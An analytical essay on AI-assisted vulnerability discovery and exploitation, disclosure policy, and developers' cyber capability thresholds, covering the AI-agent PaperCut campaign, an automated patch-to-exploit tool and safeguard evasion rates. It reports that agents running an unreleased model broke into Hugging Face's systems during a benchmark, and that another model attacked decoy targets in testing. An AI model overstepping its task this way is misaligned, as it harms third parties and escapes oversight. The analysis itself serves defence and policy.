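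Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for changing its disclosure timelines. Models can now help write fixes, so repairs should take less time. And if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a reported flaw is unlikely to stay private for 90 days. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures.

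The main objection to shorter deadlines is that many maintainers can't meet them, and publishing a flaw before there is a fix reveals it to attackers. Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It also has unpublished reports of high-severity and critical flaws that are more than 90 days old, past even the old deadline. It is giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes.

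A simple example shows how the two arguments compare. Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws. With a 90-day window, the maintainers fix all of them on day 90. With a 30-day window, they fix as many as they can on day 30, and the finder publishes the rest without a fix. The table counts the flaws that an outsider knows about before a fix exists:

| Chance that an outsider finds a given flaw within 90 days | 90-day window | 30-day window, all fixed in time | 30-day window, 20 not fixed in time |
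|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 7 | 26 |
| 60% | 60 | 26 | 41 |

The rediscovery rates in the first two rows are close to two estimates from 2017, RAND's for a secret stock of flaws and Herr and colleagues' for Android. The third is a guess at how common rediscovery might become with widespread AI search. At a 20% rediscovery rate, the shorter window is better only if maintainers miss the deadline for fewer than about 14% of the flaws. At 60%, it is better if they miss it for up to about 46%. So Anthropic's policy makes sense if rediscovery has become very common or if maintainers rarely miss the deadline.

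The example makes the short window look better than it is in one respect, because it treats a flaw known to one outsider as being as dangerous as a flaw known to everyone. Many outsiders would report a flaw they found, while a published flaw is certain to reach attackers. But publication also warns owners, who may be able to switch off the affected feature or filter out attacks.

Many projects would probably miss a 30-day deadline today. Maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the findings reported to them. In the table of Glasswing totals, over half of the flaws they acknowledged have no known patch, even though months must often have passed. curl dealt with nearly three quarters of its real defects in 13 days, but most of those defects were minor. A shorter deadline might speed up repairs by leading maintainers to put security work ahead of new features, but only if they have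 other work to put off.

The new policy has several exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will also negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose fix requires a change to an internet standard. It promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and to include a candidate patch when it has one.

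The disclosure deadline doesn't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including reports from OSS Scanner. If Anthropic later validates one, the time limit may start then. An overstretched project might therefore get more time to fix a flaw by accepting unreviewed reports than by waiting for reviewed ones, but it would also have to check the reports itself.

Waiting to publish the full details of a flaw until some time after its patch probably protects users less than it used to. The delay is meant to give them time to install the update before attackers learn how the flaw works. But an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview can work that out from the patch itself, so the delay mainly holds back attackers who lack such a model. For the hospital scanner, a wait of 30 or 45 days would have made almost no difference.

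### No window at all

curl has gone further than Anthropic for minor flaws. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report anything of low or medium severity in public, and only high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most of the work can now happen where anyone can help assess a report, write a fix or review one.

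The curl project still keeps serious flaws secret. On 7 October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl would release its next version a few weeks early because of one high-severity flaw, only the third of that severity since 2021. The release would also fix 21 lesser flaws, and the project would withhold details of the serious one until then.

Handling a flaw in public saves maintainers time, and if the flaw is minor, attackers gain little from reading about it early. The risk is that someone rates a flaw too low. In Anthropic's Windows tests, Mythos Preview took full control of a machine using a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. curl's maintainers know their code well and may make fewer such mistakes, but if they misjudge a flaw, attackers can start working on it as soon as the people trying to fix it do.

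## What recorded attacks show so far

As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most published flaws. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation dates from the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Flaws found with AI don't seem to attract more attacks than others. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Garrity calls AI's impact so far "real but modest".

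The 1.4% isn't the share of new flaws that attackers go on to use, because the 495 exploited flaws include some from earlier years. The figure fell only because the number of published CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%.

The figure of 2 in 442 is consistent with AI discovery being useless or working very well, because a flaw that defenders fix before anyone attacks it counts as unexploited. The figure will probably rise, since half of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data took 80 days or more to show evidence of an attack. It also leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found, which is the main worry about n-days.

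### Attackers have cheaper options

A better argument for the sceptics is that attackers can also break in without exploiting software flaws. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password gains nothing from a faster exploit, so AI could speed up exploitation a lot without causing many more break-ins.

GreyNoise's *At The Edge* (2026) reports that collecting login details was the most common malicious activity the company recorded between 30 August and 8 September 2026, and that almost none of it required a vulnerability. Attackers requested configuration files containing passwords from web servers, and the servers sent them. Updating the software doesn't prevent this, because the servers were working correctly.

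Attackers who use AI agents also look for easy ways into systems. Unit 42 examined a campaign in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded exploit code that others had published, and tried it. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a log, possibly from the same campaign, in which ordinary configuration settings stopped an agent from exploiting one product. The agent noted that only 84 installations were reachable and that probably none were exploitable, then looked for more widely used software.

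But GreyNoise's ranking measures activity, and requesting a file from a server takes almost no effort, so the most common kind of attack may not do the most damage. Attackers also use exploits to steal passwords. If they later use one of those passwords to enter another system, the record of that second break-in may show a stolen login but no exploit.

### More exploited flaws in Google's records

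Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives more cause for concern. It counts flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Google recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), those 141 flaws are still only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

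Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives monthly averages for all exploited flaws and for zero-days. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough figure for n-days, and Markovic's totals give the last row:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |
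| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The number of n-days nearly tripled, accounting for about 60% of the increase. Zero-days rose much less until August, when Google recorded 22, up from an average of nine or ten a month. One month could be a fluke, but a few more like it would mean that zero-days are rising sharply too.

The last row is the hardest for the sceptics to explain. The number of high-risk flaws that attackers exploited each month roughly quadrupled. Google rates a flaw as high risk if attackers can exploit it reliably and widely without overcoming a major obstacle, one of its analysts told Greig. Attackers need only a few good flaws, so a low overall rate of exploitation is not very reassuring. Some of the rise could come from Google's analysts raising a flaw's rating after attacks begin, though that should have affected the 2025 figure too.

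VulnCheck's count is several times higher than Google's because it includes flaws of any age and draws on reports from 79 sources. A third of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted were in content management systems such as WordPress, mostly in plugins.

Google's evidence about AI is weaker than its evidence about exploitation. Google says that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but only that it may have contributed to the n-day increase. The study does not include a count of AI-assisted attacks.

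Google also found that half of the flaws it identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It thinks this mainly reflects researchers' choice of targets. Google rated the likely AI discoveries medium risk more often (58% against 28%) and low risk less often (39% against 69%), which leaves about 3% of each group above medium.

Hacktron's AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. In this case, a discovery meant to help defenders also helped attackers, but the same thing happens with flaws that people find. Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

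### Why time to exploit can't settle the dispute

The statistic that people quote most often is Mandiant's mean time to exploit, which was minus seven days for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*. xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, collects the earlier figures:

| Year | Mean time from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
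| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The mean time to exploit a flaw fell by 58 days between 2018–19 and 2023, but by only 12 days over the next two years. AI agents that could find and confirm flaws in real software on their own arrived in mid-2025, so something else must explain most of the fall.

Other trackers also show shorter times, but they measure different things. According to IT Brief New Zealand (2026), the Zero Day Clock project measures the time from public disclosure to the first detected attack, and its mean fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus 8 hours by 23 July 2026. Garrity measures from publication of the CVE entry, and his median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

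These figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. They can't show how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw, because a typical flaw has no known attack.

The mean also depends on how many of the exploited flaws were zero-days. In this invented example, a tracker has 100 exploited flaws each year:

| What changes | Zero-days | N-days | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
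| Starting point | 50, attacked 20 days before the patch | 50, attacked 20 days after | 0 days |
| More zero-day attacks | 70, 20 days before | 30, 20 days after | −8 days |
| Faster n-day exploits | 50, 20 days before | 50, 4 days after | −8 days |
| Investigators trace zero-day attacks further back | 50, 36 days before | 50, 20 days after | −8 days |

Only the row on faster n-day exploits covers a case where attackers have become quicker at exploiting patched flaws. In the last row, investigators have improved and attackers have changed nothing.

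The mean time from patch to exploitation can rise even while attackers do more damage. If attackers were exploiting 100 flaws at a mean of 0 days, and AI let them exploit 50 more n-days in obscure software, each 60 days after the patch, the mean would rise to 20 days even though attackers would be exploiting 50% more flaws.

The share of zero-days among exploited flaws varies widely between trackers. The Zero Day Clock put it at over 80% in July. In Google's data for 2026 it was about 61%, down from about 76% in 2025. Garrity found evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication for 23% of exploited flaws, down from 29%. With shares this different, the trackers would report very different means even if attackers exploited n-days at the same speed in all three datasets.

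Garrity's figures come closest to isolating the speed of n-day exploitation. The share of flaws attacked by publication day fell, so a rise in zero-days can't explain the shorter median time to exploitation. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, close to the comparable figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), so the fall in the median must come mostly from flaws that attackers took more than a month to exploit. If many attackers were using AI to turn patches into exploits within hours, we would expect more flaws to be exploited in the first month. But this count would not change if attackers exploited the same flaws in two days instead of twenty.

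### How quickly organisations patch

xm4ch1ne also estimates that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair high-severity and critical flaws, and that this has not improved as attackers have become faster. By this account, the average time to exploit dropped below the average time to repair in about 2020, so attackers were ahead in the n-day race before AI could help them much.

Comparing these averages exaggerates the danger, because organisations have to repair all serious flaws while attackers exploit only a few. An organisation could take 60 days to fix most flaws and still be fairly safe if it knew which ones to fix first. Garrity describes a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that is based on this idea. It recommends ranking flaws by risk and patching the worst within as little as three days, for example when there is evidence that attackers are using them.

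### The PaperCut campaign

An attack on PaperCut in August 2026 shows the harm that a few days' delay can do. PaperCut makes software that organisations use to track and charge for printing. Self-hosted versions normally have full control of the Windows server they run on and usually connect to the organisation's central directory of user accounts.

On 27 August PaperCut published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws that together let an outsider bypass the login and run commands. Four days later, a probably Russian-speaking attacker started work on them. GreyNoise (2026) had been tracking one of the attacker's internet addresses since early July and reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute:

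| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace, downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the patch, and searches for public exploits |
| 15:54 | The attacker compares the two versions and develops exploits |
| 16:26 | The target list has 1,005 possible addresses |
| 16:35 | The attacker builds a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
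| 18:39 | First real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that victim's Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | The total passes 223 systems |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker first broke in just under four hours after opening the workspace. The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents, using OpenAI's Codex software to run them with a DeepSeek model, so the campaign did not depend on any of the restricted American models.

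GreyNoise counts at least 440 compromised PaperCut systems in 48 countries. It linked 425 of them to 395 victim organisations, some of which had more than one compromised system, and could not link the other 15 to a named organisation. Nearly half of the systems (204) were in education, probably because schools and universities are common PaperCut customers.

The attacker collected login details from 280 systems but gained full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations. At one American high school this took seven minutes. The attacker hadn't followed up on many of the break-ins when GreyNoise last looked, so the low number isn't evidence that the other networks were well defended. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to someone else.

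### What AI did in the PaperCut campaign

The 26-second figure is the most striking but probably the least relevant to AI, because an ordinary script can run a working exploit against many servers at once. The WannaCry worm, for example, spread around the world in 2017 without AI.

The four hours of preparation are better evidence. The agents compared the versions, wrote and tested the exploits, built the practice network and improved the target list, doing several of these jobs at once. During the main campaign they also found and fixed a bug in their own tools without help. A skilled team could have done all of this, but only with more people or more time.

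None of the methods were new. Comparing versions is a decades-old technique. PaperCut is written in Java, and compiled Java is usually much easier to turn back into readable code than the Windows kernel. After the first break-in, the attacker relied on publicly available hacking tools. One of the three routes to full control of a network used two flaws from 2021 that some victims still hadn't patched.

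Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes a campaign against the same two flaws, though possibly by a different attacker. The attacker's tools managed more than 500 targets, worked on up to 200 at a time and retried failures for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that AI mainly reduced human effort and did not produce a new technique. This fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that cheaper labour would make more organisations worth attacking. A school's print server is a plausible example of a target that was once hardly worth an expert's time.

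The agents also made mistakes that a careful person might have avoided. The attacker had told them to leave out 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised systems in eight of those countries. Nine of those systems were in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents ignored the list. Errors like this are a problem for criminals who avoid certain countries so as not to provoke the local police.

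Defenders could have stopped the campaign by ordinary means. An organisation that met CISA's three-day patching deadline would have fixed these two flaws before the attacker opened the workspace. In at least one case, a web filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack.

The campaign would barely show up in exploitation statistics. PaperCut adds two to a count of exploited flaws, whether attackers hit one system or 440. The campaign may not count as fast n-day exploitation either. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) describes the flaws as "actively exploited" when it mentions the emergency patches of 27 August. If someone was already exploiting the flaws by then, a tracker would classify both as zero-days and record a time to exploit of zero or less. The four-hour exploit that hit hundreds of organisations would then not affect the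 mean time to exploit.

### The attack server that Google found

The PaperCut attacker lost almost four days before starting. A tool called exploit_agent could remove this delay. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes the tool, which Google's researchers found on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that the tool watched popular web applications for security updates. When one appeared, the tool compared the code from before and after the patch, worked out which flaw the patch repaired, wrote an exploit, and launched it automatically. Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* adds that the tool was connected to several language models and was built for real attacks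 rather than as a research demonstration.

People could already do each of these steps, and had automated some of them. Criminals have long used scanners that try known exploits on every server they can reach, but someone had to write each exploit first. With exploit_agent, a language model writes the exploits too. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes this in the headline as having "no human in the loop", which is fair for a single attack, though someone still had to build the tool, connect it to the models and set it running.

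If the tool works well, it would matter most for patches that nobody would otherwise have studied. A human attacker reads only the advisories that look promising, whereas a program can try every update to every application on its list for a few dollars per update. Owners of less popular plugins and web tools could then no longer count on attackers ignoring them.

It is unclear how well the tool works. In laboratory tests, even strong models failed to exploit more than half of the patches they were given, although web applications are generally easier targets than browsers or operating systems. Exploits launched without human review may also fail or alert the target. Finding the tool on a server shows that an attacker had built it, but measuring the harm requires counting victims, as GreyNoise did for PaperCut.

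These cases all involve known flaws. The one publicly reported zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI, in May 2026, probably failed partly because of the criminals' errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This suggests AI has so far helped attackers more with n-days than with zero-days. But investigators are much more likely to notice careless attackers. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Unit 42 learned about its campaign because the agent had accidentally made its files public. An attacker who used AI to find a zero-day and then exploited it quietly against a few valuable targets would leave far less evidence.

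## How the argument bears on capability thresholds in developer frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards. If AI discovery mainly helps defenders and AI exploitation mainly helps attackers, a model's skill at exploiting known flaws (n-days) should trigger safeguards before its skill at finding new ones does. None of the main cyber thresholds mentions n-days, and several would miss a model that was good only at exploiting them.

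### The thresholds

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are the most detailed. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally ...". OpenAI then needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

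A model can reach the higher level, Critical, in either of two ways:

- With tools but no human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

At this level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

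In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but it has kept using the High and Critical levels since then. It rated a model Critical in September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still assesses models against both levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, has three cyber tiers, and the top two closely follow High and Critical.

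The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but listed cyber operations, including the discovery of zero-day exploit chains, among the abilities that needed further investigation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set its threshold at the point where a model could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 named two hacking outcomes. One was automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network, such as a fully patched one. The other was automatically finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could find and patch them.

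Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. The 2025 wording of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta may therefore no longer be in force, but it shows the main options:

| What triggers the threshold | Where it appears | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | OpenAI Critical, Meta | Attackers gain most from flaws that nobody can patch |
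| Finding and exploiting any flaw that matters in practice | OpenAI High | A shortage of skilled labour holds attackers back |
| Running whole attacks | OpenAI High and Critical, Meta | An exploit is only one step, and the other steps still limit attackers |
| Added real-world harm | Google DeepMind | The developer can estimate harm before it happens |

A model that only finds flaws doesn't meet any of these thresholds, and every threshold that mentions finding flaws also requires the model to exploit them. This fits the view that such a model is mostly useful to defenders.

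OpenAI worries that a model at its High level could upset the balance between attack and defence by increasing the volume of existing attacks, which is close to Murphy and Stone's argument about cheaper labour. It sets its Critical level at new zero-days and new attack methods for a different reason, which is that they are "unpredictable and scarce".

### A model that exploits patches but finds nothing new

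Suppose a model turns 8 of 21 recent patches into working exploits, as Mythos Preview did for Windows, but can't find any new flaws.

This model probably reaches OpenAI's High level, though the wording is ambiguous. The general test is whether a model removes a bottleneck, and Xiao and colleagues think the bottleneck of scarce expertise in exploit development has "largely fallen away". OpenAI's example about vulnerabilities requires a model to both discover and exploit them, and this model only exploits known ones. But that is only an example, and OpenAI could also count working out a flaw from its patch as a kind of discovery.

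OpenAI's legal framework is less clear, because a new exploit for a published flaw could fit either its lowest or its middle tier. The lowest tier covers material help to active operations that use "known attack methodologies", and the middle tier covers removing bottlenecks for small organisations.

The model doesn't reach Critical by the zero-day route. The other route requires new attack strategies, which a test on patches doesn't measure. Even a model that could run the whole PaperCut campaign might not qualify, because none of the methods in that campaign were new.

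Under Meta's 2025 wording, the model would cross neither threshold. One outcome involves a fully patched corporate network, where n-day exploits don't work, and the other requires zero-days. An attacker could still use the model against the hospital scanner for 17 months.

Under Google DeepMind's wording, whether a model that exploits known flaws reaches the threshold depends on how much extra harm its exploits would cause. That harm depends on how many machines are unpatched and how many attackers have the model.

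### A model that finds many flaws but exploits few

Now suppose a model finds 300 new flaws in browsers and operating systems but can exploit only three of them.

The system might reach OpenAI's High level, since it automates discovery on a large scale and does some exploitation, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many exploits are enough. It probably doesn't reach Critical, because that level requires exploits in "many" systems and three exploits can cover at most three. It also fails Meta's requirement of reliable exploitation, because its success rate is 1%.

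Meta's threshold is harder to apply because it depends on whether attackers can use flaws before defenders patch them. The same model could stay below the threshold if Mozilla runs it first and fixes every flaw it finds, but cross it if Mozilla doesn't.

| Threshold | Exploits 8 of 21 patches, finds no new flaws | Finds 300 new flaws, exploits three |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Probably crosses | Unclear |
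| OpenAI Critical | No, unless it can also run new kinds of attack | Probably not |
| Anthropic (2025) | No formal threshold | No formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Depends on the estimated harm | Depends on the estimated harm |
| Meta (2025) | No | Probably not |

The second model resembles Claude Opus 4.6, which was far better at finding Firefox flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic made Opus 4.6 generally available, which looks reasonable if we consider most attackers, who couldn't have used the flaws it found. An intelligence agency with its own exploit developers could have used many more of them. OpenAI's Critical level also leaves out this combination of a model and human experts, because its zero-day route covers only what a model can do "without human intervention".

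A model's weakness at exploitation may also not last, as Mythos Preview showed within about a month. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for exploitation, and that the same general improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting. A developer that waits for a model to cross the threshold before building safeguards could have very little time to build them.

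### How clear the line was in practice

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and its tests show how hard it is to separate exploiting known flaws from finding new ones. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. While exploiting these, Astra found two zero-days by itself and used them in an attack.

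Wijayadi and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 do something similar when it assessed a patched bug as too weak. So models that are very good at exploiting known flaws (n-days) but can't find new ones may be rare. Developers might still want to test for both abilities, because one can become dangerous before the other.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. The results are impressive, but they cover only two systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how many systems count as "many".

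Mythos Preview might have met the same definition in April, since it had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, which scored almost the same as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, only High. The two models may differ in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. Still, a threshold that uses words like "many" and "hardened" leaves most of the decision to the developer.

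### The case for a threshold on n-days

The strongest reason to test for n-day exploitation is that models can do it earlier. Even Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each exploited one Firefox flaw when given a patch that showed them where to look. A developer that tests only for zero-days could release a model that already helps attackers exploit known flaws.

N-day exploits are also cheap, and they most endanger people who can't patch quickly. OpenAI tracks only risks that are "net new" compared with the tools of 2021, but it counts an outcome as new if a different kind of attacker can now achieve it, or if attackers can now achieve it at a different scale or cost. Cheap n-day exploits plausibly meet that condition, even though comparing patches is an old technique.

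N-day tests are also easier to score. The tester knows that each old version contains a flaw, and can check an exploit against the patched version. But if a model finds no zero-days in a program, the model may be weak or the program may have few flaws left.

However, a model may remember a known flaw from its training data. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported. To guard against memorisation, an n-day test needs a steady supply of recent patches. Both OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues used such patches.

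The more serious objection is that defenders need n-day exploits too. Shehada and Qian want phone makers to build them to find out which fixes are urgent. Blocking all such work would deny those companies that information, while attackers could switch to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. This is a better argument for giving vetted defenders access than for having no threshold.

### The case for a threshold on zero-days

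A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no patch yet, so it threatens both the Firefox user who updates the same day and the hospital that takes 17 months. Defenders can still use filters and other general protections, but they may not know they need them. If a developer wants to stop attacks that even careful organisations can't prevent, zero-days are the natural place to set the threshold.

Whether an n-day attack reaches a developer's threshold depends on how much harm the developer is trying to prevent. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. WannaCry, an n-day attack, cost more than $4 billion, about 2% of $200 billion, the low end of that range. The definition in OpenAI's legal framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses, and WannaCry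 cost about four times that dollar amount.

A developer that wants to prevent only the largest disasters therefore has more reason to focus on zero-days, while one that also wants to prevent another WannaCry has to worry about n-days too. But hospitals and industrial plants are among the slowest to patch, so an n-day attack on them could conceivably reach the higher threshold by killing or injuring people.

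The main drawback of a zero-day threshold is that defenders use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Mozilla could not have fixed 271 bugs in one release if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself. OpenAI and Meta partly avoid this problem because their thresholds require a model to develop exploits as well as discover flaws. A strict threshold on discovery alone would restrict the ability defenders need most, even in a model that gave most attackers little they could use.

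Both arguments could be right, which suggests two levels. N-day exploitation would trigger the lower level, which would require safeguards against misuse, and autonomous zero-day exploitation would trigger the higher one. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are close to this, but High would cover n-day exploitation more reliably if OpenAI named it explicitly.

### Judging by the effect on both sides

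A threshold on any single ability ignores what defenders do with the model. A developer could instead ask whether a release would leave users safer overall. In a related argument, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited period for giving defenders advanced AI before attackers can easily get similar abilities. On this view, withholding a model also has a downside, because each month of delay leaves less time to equip defenders.

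The difficulty is predicting the overall effect before release. Suppose a new model leads to fixes for 300 flaws in 300 different programs, each on 10,000 machines. The earlier example of how a fix can raise total harm gives the expected number of attacks per flaw:

| Share of machines patched late | Expected machines hit per flaw, before and after the fix | Change across 300 flaws |
|---|---|---|
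| 5% | 200 → 100 | 30,000 fewer |
| 30% | 200 → 600 | 120,000 more |

The model and its test scores are the same in both rows. The result depends on how quickly other people install updates, which a developer can't measure in a laboratory. It can also change with the period chosen, since these invented figures cover only one year.

The developer also profits from releasing the model, so it has a reason to be optimistic about the benefits. Outsiders would struggle to correct its estimate even after release, because public records of attacks rarely show which model an attacker used.

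A limited release can reduce this uncertainty. If vetted defenders use the model first, the developer learns how many real flaws they find and how many they fix. But it learns little about what attackers would do with general access. It may be more practical to let test results trigger a review, and then consider the effects on both attackers and defenders when choosing safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't clearly account for both, because it refers to added harm and doesn't subtract the harm that defenders prevent.

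### Mythos Preview and Fable

Five days after version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber skills, an area where the company's policy had previously called only for investigation. The model's system card, which describes its safety testing, stated that this decision did not come from the policy's requirements.

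The policy has also become less like a set of fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and rules for regular risk reports, some with external review. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary.

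Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without waiting for an agreed definition of dangerous cyber ability, which shows that a company can act cautiously without a threshold. But outsiders had no rule by which to judge the decision. Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to release the model widely, and a competitor with a similar policy could have done so.

Anthropic later offered a single underlying model in two versions, described in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

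A threshold based only on ability would put Fable and Mythos in the same category, because they have the same capabilities and differ in what each user is allowed to do. Setting permissions by user suits a model that both attackers and defenders want, since Anthropic can restrict attackers without taking the model away from every defender.

It is less certain whether the policy required the split. Anthropic's list of policy versions shows that the company revised a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and that revision could explain the biology safeguards. The cyber safeguards seem to continue the voluntary approach Anthropic took with Mythos Preview, unless it has added a formal cyber threshold since 2025.

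### Astra, where the framework did apply

OpenAI's framework directly affected its work on Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls and started monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later.

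Even here, OpenAI's commitment was open to interpretation. The company had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it kept working on Astra wherever the new controls were in place. That is consistent with the commitment if those controls already met a Critical standard, which the 2025 framework doesn't define, or if failing to rule out Critical doesn't count as reaching it. According to OpenAI's legal framework, the company has in the past treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

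The final arrangement resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI made Astra generally available with safeguards and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through its Daybreak Blue programme. The threshold seems to have affected the timing and the public explanation more than who eventually got access.

The framework was also weak in how it covered models still under development. In a test in July, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model were supposed to be working on the ExploitGym benchmark, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because the company had underestimated its capabilities. A threshold that applies only at release would not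 prevent an incident like this, and a model can cause harm without a malicious user.

OpenAI later built tests with decoy targets, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra was the more capable hacker, so a threshold based on skill alone would have wrongly ranked it as the greater risk for this behavior.

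### When safeguards carry the decision

Once a developer releases a dangerous model with restrictions, safety depends on how well those restrictions work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, watches for suspicious accounts and can block them.

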